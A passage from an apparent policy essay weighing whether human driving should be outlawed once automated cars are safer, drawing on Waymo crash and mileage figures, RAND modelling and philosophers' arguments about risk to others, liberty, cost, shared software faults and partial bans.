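| IEEE Spectrum, 2014 | "Optional by 2024, mandatory by 2044" | Optional for taxi passengers in a few cities |
| More cautious researchers, 2015–16 | Two or three decades before widespread use | Still open |
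| Ford, 2016 | Commercial cars with no option for human takeover by 2021 | Not launched |
| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated cars at about the same time | Sold a Level 3 system for up to 60 km/h, then dropped it |

Optimists overestimated how quickly driverless cars would spread, though they were nearly right about when one would first carry the public. The speed of the spread matters far more for a ban on human driving than the date of the first ride.

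Most of the forecasts from 2026 come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Clubic reports that Tesla has delayed unsupervised driving to 2027, presumably in customers' own cars, since its robotaxis already drive without a supervisor. Tesla sells subscriptions to the supervised version, so it benefits if customers think the unsupervised one is close. According to Perez, Mercedes-Benz forecasts Level 4 some time after 2030, which lets the company present its retreat from Level 3 as a matter of timing. Neither company has said when machines will drive better than people almost everywhere.

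### How long replacement would take

Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, the latest figure. That is about 51 million miles in three months, or 205 million a year at that rate. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's cars cover about one mile in 16,000.

The time they would need to match the national total depends heavily on growth:

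| Yearly growth in Waymo's mileage | Years to reach 3.3 trillion miles a year |
| --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 24 |
| 100 percent (doubling) | 14 |
| 200 percent (tripling) | 9 |

If Waymo doubled its annual mileage every year for ten years, it would still drive only about 6 percent of American miles. Most of that growth would come in the last four years, when factories would have to build tens of millions of cars that could drive on every kind of road. Waymo may not be doubling its mileage now. An earlier release put the total at about 170 million miles. If that release came one quarter before the one that reported 220 million, the fleet added about 50 million miles in one quarter and 51 million in the next. It has since lost its freeway routes as well.

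Another estimate comes from how quickly private cars are replaced. The United States has some 290 million vehicles, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle were automated from tomorrow and each replaced an old one, the change would take about 18 years, ending in 2044, the year in the IEEE Spectrum headline. But carmakers aren't selling any such cars to the public yet. If the automated share of new sales instead rose steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, replacement would take about 23 years from the start of that rise.

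Shared cars could make this switch much faster. Waymo's roughly 3,900 vehicles average about 53,000 miles a year each, nearly four times what a typical American driver does. At that rate, about 62 million robotaxis could cover all American driving, which is only four years of new-car sales. Sparrow and Howard expect something like this because private cars sit unused 95 percent of the time. But people tend to travel at the same hours, so meeting rush-hour demand would take many more than 62 million. Robotaxis also drive empty between fares, especially in the countryside, where passengers are far apart.

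### Whether to wait for much safer machines

Regulators can speed up or slow down the shift away from human driving by deciding how well a machine must drive before the public may use it. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives would be lost while the country waited for perfect self-driving cars, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

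Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good*, a study for RAND. They compared a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that Kalra and Groves modelled 500 scenarios, which varied in how the cars are introduced, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve.

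Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* gives Kalra and Groves's results for two periods. Over 15 years, the permissive policy of introducing the vehicles sooner saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the conditions they tested. Over 30 years, waiting didn't reduce deaths in any condition, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

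A much simpler model shows which assumptions matter. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and automated cars take over another 2 percent of all driving each year once they are allowed. These are the lives saved over 20 years under four invented histories:

| History | Lives saved |
| --- | --- |
| Allow cars now at 10 percent safer, and they improve to 90 percent over ten years | 137,000 |
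| Allow cars now at 10 percent safer, and they never improve | 17,000 |
| Wait ten years, then allow cars that are 90 percent safer | 40,000 |
| Allow cars now, ban them for ten years after two years of bad publicity, then allow cars that are 90 percent safer | 26,000 |

Early release is much better in the top row, but little of the benefit comes from the slightly safer cars themselves. Only about 26,000 of the 137,000 lives are saved in the first ten years. The rest are saved later, because excellent cars are already common by then. In the second row, where the cars never improve, waiting would have been better.

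So the case for early release depends on cars continuing to improve after release, and it is stronger if release speeds up that improvement. This is plausible, although Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes shows that experience doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Developers can also learn from test cars with a safety driver, without a public release.

Public reaction could undo the benefit too, as the bottom row shows. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one terrible crash. Waymo kept operating, so the damage was mostly limited to Cruise, but a worse crash could lead to a wider ban.

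Waymo has already passed the 75 percent threshold for injuries in the cities where it operates. The RAND study matters more for newer companies and for roads where no fleet has a proven safety record.

### The case for making human driving illegal

Letting machines onto the road doesn't require taking people off it. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University, argue that one leads to the other. Their argument has four steps:

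1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it.
2. The public tolerates the risk from ordinary driving because car travel has required it, but resents any risk beyond that. This is why people support drunk-driving laws.
3. Once machines endanger others less than human drivers do, car travel no longer requires the extra risk from human drivers.
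4. A person who takes the wheel then endangers others unnecessarily, as a drunk driver does, so the law should forbid it.

Sparrow and Howard call a person who drives when a machine would drive more safely "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They expect courts to act against human driving before legislatures do. They predict that someone will switch off a good automated system, drive the car themselves and injure a pedestrian, who will sue for negligence and probably win. Injured people could also sue carmakers for fitting a steering wheel at all.

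Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that a person must not choose a way of reaching a goal that endangers others significantly more than another way that is equally available, about as effective and about as cheap. They think this explains why drunk driving is wrong even when taking a taxi would be a nuisance, and they would count a 5 or 10 percent increase in risk as significant. For the principle to rule out human driving, automated cars must be as easy to get as ordinary ones, similar in cost, as useful for the trips people make, and less dangerous to others.

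Müller and Gogoll also conclude that governments should ban human drivers from regular traffic once machines are significantly safer. They reject the defence that the risk from traffic is too small to matter, and argue that people don't accept such risks without getting something in return. On this view, we accept the risk from each other's driving because we all benefit from being able to drive, and we have less reason to accept it when a machine offers the same benefit with less risk.

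Waymo's record supports the claim about danger to others, at least on city streets. Its cars have had 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 88 percent fewer than the roughly 201 that human drivers would have had. For injury crashes of every kind, the average human rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, so the comparison with drunk driving is not absurd on those streets. But the human average includes drunk drivers, so the gap is smaller for a sober, careful driver.

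The other conditions are further from being met. Bhargava and Berkey limit their argument to Level 5 cars, which don't exist, so under their argument nobody yet has a duty to stop driving. Sparrow and Howard would accept Level 4 cars that can handle cities and paved country roads, but no car on sale can do that.

### Liberty and small risks

Udo di Fabio, a former judge on Germany's constitutional court, objects on grounds of liberty to making people give up driving. "People should be able to decide whether to surrender the steering wheel or not," he said in an interview with Volkswagen, discussed in CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). In the United States, the writer Alex Roy founded the Human Driving Association to defend the right to own a car with a steering wheel, according to Turtle Garage.

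The usual reply is that liberty covers only risks to oneself. The law professor Michael Dorf wrote in Verdict (2016) that a motorcyclist who refuses a helmet has an understandable case, because the rider is mainly the one in danger. A driver who refuses a safer car also endangers other people. Dorf also compared automated driving to turn signals. Few cars had them before the 1940s, and now nobody claims a right to drive without them, although hand signals would work.

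Defenders of human driving can answer that the law doesn't forbid every unnecessary risk to others, only those above some threshold. At the national death rate, a machine that was 80 percent safer would prevent one death in about 7,700 years of a typical person's driving. Someone who chose to drive for sixty years would have a less than 1 percent chance of causing a death that the machine would have avoided, and the victim might be the driver.

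Opponents of a ban on human driving can add that we already let people drive for fun. A pleasure drive adds the whole risk of driving, since the person could have stayed at home. Driving to work instead of letting a machine do it adds only the difference between the human risk and the machine's. If we allow the pleasure drive, it seems odd to forbid the commute.

Bhargava and Berkey accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They think driving on public roads just for pleasure is already often wrong, and that people who enjoy it should use racetracks and private roads. Few people share that view of a Sunday drive, so the argument is fairly hard to accept.

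A better reply is that legislators regulate whole classes of behaviour. Most drunk drivers also get home without hitting anybody, but almost everyone supports the ban because the small risks add up over millions of trips. If machines were 80 percent safer everywhere, about 31,000 more Americans would die each year with humans driving than with machines. Some would be drivers who had accepted the risk, but many would be passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. A threshold based only on one person's driving would leave them out.

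Still, an act can be wrong without being something the law should forbid. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, defends a principle much like Bhargava and Berkey's but says that it doesn't by itself justify a ban. He also limits it to cases where the existing practice does significant harm and the alternative does significantly less. Driving would meet that test if the machines are as good elsewhere as Waymo's are in its cities. It would meet the test much less clearly if the machines were 10 percent safer than the average driver, though Bhargava and Berkey would count that difference as enough.

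### Cost and places without service

People in rural Montana can't hail a Waymo, and a ban on human driving there would leave many of them unable to get to work. Supporters of a ban generally accept this. Turner's principle applies only to people who can afford and access an alternative to driving themselves, so someone in central Phoenix might have a duty to stop driving that someone in rural Montana doesn't.

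Cost also varies from person to person. If automation added $10,000 to the price of a car that lasts 200,000 miles, it would cost 5 cents a mile, or $675 a year for a typical driver. A well-paid engineer might hardly notice. But a care worker who drives a fifteen-year-old car between clients has to choose between keeping it and buying a new one, and that difference in cost is many times larger. Bhargava and Berkey say she does nothing wrong if she keeps driving her old car.

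For this reason they oppose an immediate ban on driving and would instead stop the sale of new human-driven cars, leaving a long transition for the old ones. Governments could shorten this transition with tax credits for automated cars, extra taxes on human-driven ones or a scheme to buy old cars back. Scrapping working cars early would harm the environment and use money that could have paid for other safety measures.

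Automated cars could carry people who are too young, too old or too ill to drive. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that travel by people who now drive little or not at all could raise total mileage by up to 14 percent. Even with that increase, total deaths would fall by 77 percent if deaths per mile fell by 80 percent. But these people could use automated cars without a ban on others driving.

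### New victims, shared faults and hacking

An automated fleet would kill some people who would have survived with human drivers, for example by driving into a flooded road. Toby Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher quoted by Turtle Garage, says we will reach zero road deaths only "by removing the human", but machines would still make mistakes of their own.

Sparrow and Howard take this objection most seriously for careful drivers, because forcing them to use a machine that drives better than the average person but not better than they do seems to sacrifice them for the benefit of others. They answer that every transport policy puts somebody at risk, and that governments should choose the one that saves the most lives. They also expect machines to overtake the best human drivers soon after overtaking the average ones.

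A careful driver could gain if everyone switched to self-driving cars, even if the cars never drove as well as she does. Suppose half her risk of dying on the road comes from her own mistakes and half from other drivers' mistakes, and that the machine makes 20 percent more mistakes than she does but 80 percent fewer than the others do. If risk is proportional to mistakes, the switch would cut her risk by 30 percent.

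| Who switches to the machine | Her risk, compared with 100 now |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100 |
| Only she does | 110 |
| Everybody | 70 |
| Everybody except her | 60 |

A careful driver is safer if everyone switches to automated driving than if no one does, so requiring everyone to switch doesn't sacrifice her. She would be safer still if everyone else switched and she kept driving. Because the same is true of every careful driver, voluntary switching could stall, which is a reason to require the switch by law. Her benefit depends on how much of her risk comes from other drivers, and someone who mostly drives alone on empty roads might be worse off.

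Shared software can lead many cars to make the same mistake at once. Sparrow and Howard observe that all the cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. When seven Waymos drove into closed lanes on one day, the thousands of other drivers on the road did not make that mistake. If human driving were banned, a handful of software systems might drive all the cars in the country.

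If machines cut road deaths from 40,000 to 8,000 a year, about 22 people would die each day. An update that made every car a hundred times as dangerous would kill about 2,200 a day, and within about two weeks the extra deaths would equal the lives saved in a year. Companies would surely notice before then. If they had sent the update to only 1 percent of cars at first, it would kill about 22 extra people a day while they found the fault. Releasing updates in stages and using several independent suppliers would remove most of this danger, but a fault that appears only in snow could still reach every car before the first snowfall.

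A fleet can also fail by stopping. The San Francisco power cut left robotaxis blocking junctions while people drove round them. If this happened during a wildfire or an earthquake in a city without human drivers, nobody could drive round the stopped cars. That is a good reason to keep some way to move a car by hand at low speed.

Hacking resembles a bad update, except that an attacker can time it to do the most harm. HRI Podcast's *Autonomous Vehicles Future Transportation* (2019) mentions hackers who took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee. The Jeep was an ordinary car with a human driver, so a steering wheel alone gives little protection once a car's electronics are connected to the internet. But a driver can at least notice that something is wrong and try to stop, while passengers in a hacked robotaxi might have no brake. Automation also gives attackers more to gain, since anyone who could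 send a false update might control thousands of cars at once.

Staged releases help less against hacking, because an intruder may be able to bypass them. A stop button wired separately from the driving computer would help more. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such an attack, so it is hard to weigh against tens of thousands of lives a year. But the risk justifies demanding proof of security before banning human driving, while people can still choose another kind of car.

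### What people would accept

Good crash figures don't ensure public support. Around 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Waymo's test vans, threw rocks at them and tried to run them off the road. Attitudes may have changed now that Waymo carries paying passengers in several cities, but people who are willing to ride in a robotaxi may still not want to give up their own cars.

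The Department for Transport's survey evidence suggests that a higher safety standard could increase support for automated vehicles in Britain. If people want these vehicles to be much safer before allowing them, they will probably want at least as much safety before making them compulsory.

Sales offer another clue about whether people want to stop driving. Tesla's supervised system has sold well, while Mercedes-Benz and BMW found few buyers for Level 3. Many people evidently like to hand over the driving when the price and the roads suit them, but all of these customers have kept the option of taking it back.

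Sparrow and Howard ask why the public has never demanded speed limiters in every car, although they too would save many lives. They think it is because a limiter takes something away from the driver, while automation frees the driver from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for someone who refuses automation. This may be true of commuters in traffic jams. But a law against driving would also take something away, and Sparrow and Howard concede that governments will struggle to win support for an outright ban even when it would reduce deaths.

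### Restricting some drivers, roads or cars first

A government could get most of the benefit by starting with the most dangerous drivers. In the earlier made-up example, impaired people drive 5 percent of the miles and have 30 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2 for sober, alert drivers. If everyone rode in machines as good as Waymo's, which have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, crashes would fall by 80 percent. If only the impaired drivers did so, crashes would still fall by 43 percent, and everyone else could keep driving.

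Those drivers are hard to identify before they set off. Courts can restrict people with convictions, as some American states now do with speed limiters. If such people drove a third of the impaired miles, restricting them would cut crashes by only 14 percent. Detectors in every car could catch more, but they would sometimes stop a sober person. That mistake would be much less serious in an automated car, which could drive the person home.

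Restricting human driving by place is easier to enforce. *A Future Without Human Driving* (2020) points out that many cities have begun to ban cars from their centres, and suggests that automated vehicles are especially promising there. A city centre comes close to meeting Bhargava and Berkey's conditions if robotaxis have a good record there, buses run often and most people can park at the edge. A ban could still be unfair to a plumber with a van full of tools, so it would need exemptions until automated vans could do the same job.

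Other restrictions would apply to particular cars. Sparrow and Howard suggest that governments could require every new car to drive itself, with no manual option, or forbid people from manually driving any car that can drive itself. The second rule would impose little burden, since it affects only people who already own the safer alternative. But it would give people who love driving a reason to buy or keep older cars with fewer safety features, which could make the roads more dangerous for a time.

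An automated backup for human drivers could make any of these rules less urgent. If the backup prevented half of the crashes that people cause, and full automation prevented 80 percent, human driving would lead to 30 more crashes than full automation for every 100 that human drivers have now. Without the backup, it would lead to 80 more. Human driving would still be two and a half times as dangerous as full automation, so Bhargava and Berkey would still object to it, but a legislator might reasonably decide that the freedom to drive was worth the added risk.

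A ban in one city centre is also easy to reverse. If a software update went wrong, officials could let people drive there again the same day, provided enough of them still had cars with steering wheels and knew how to drive.
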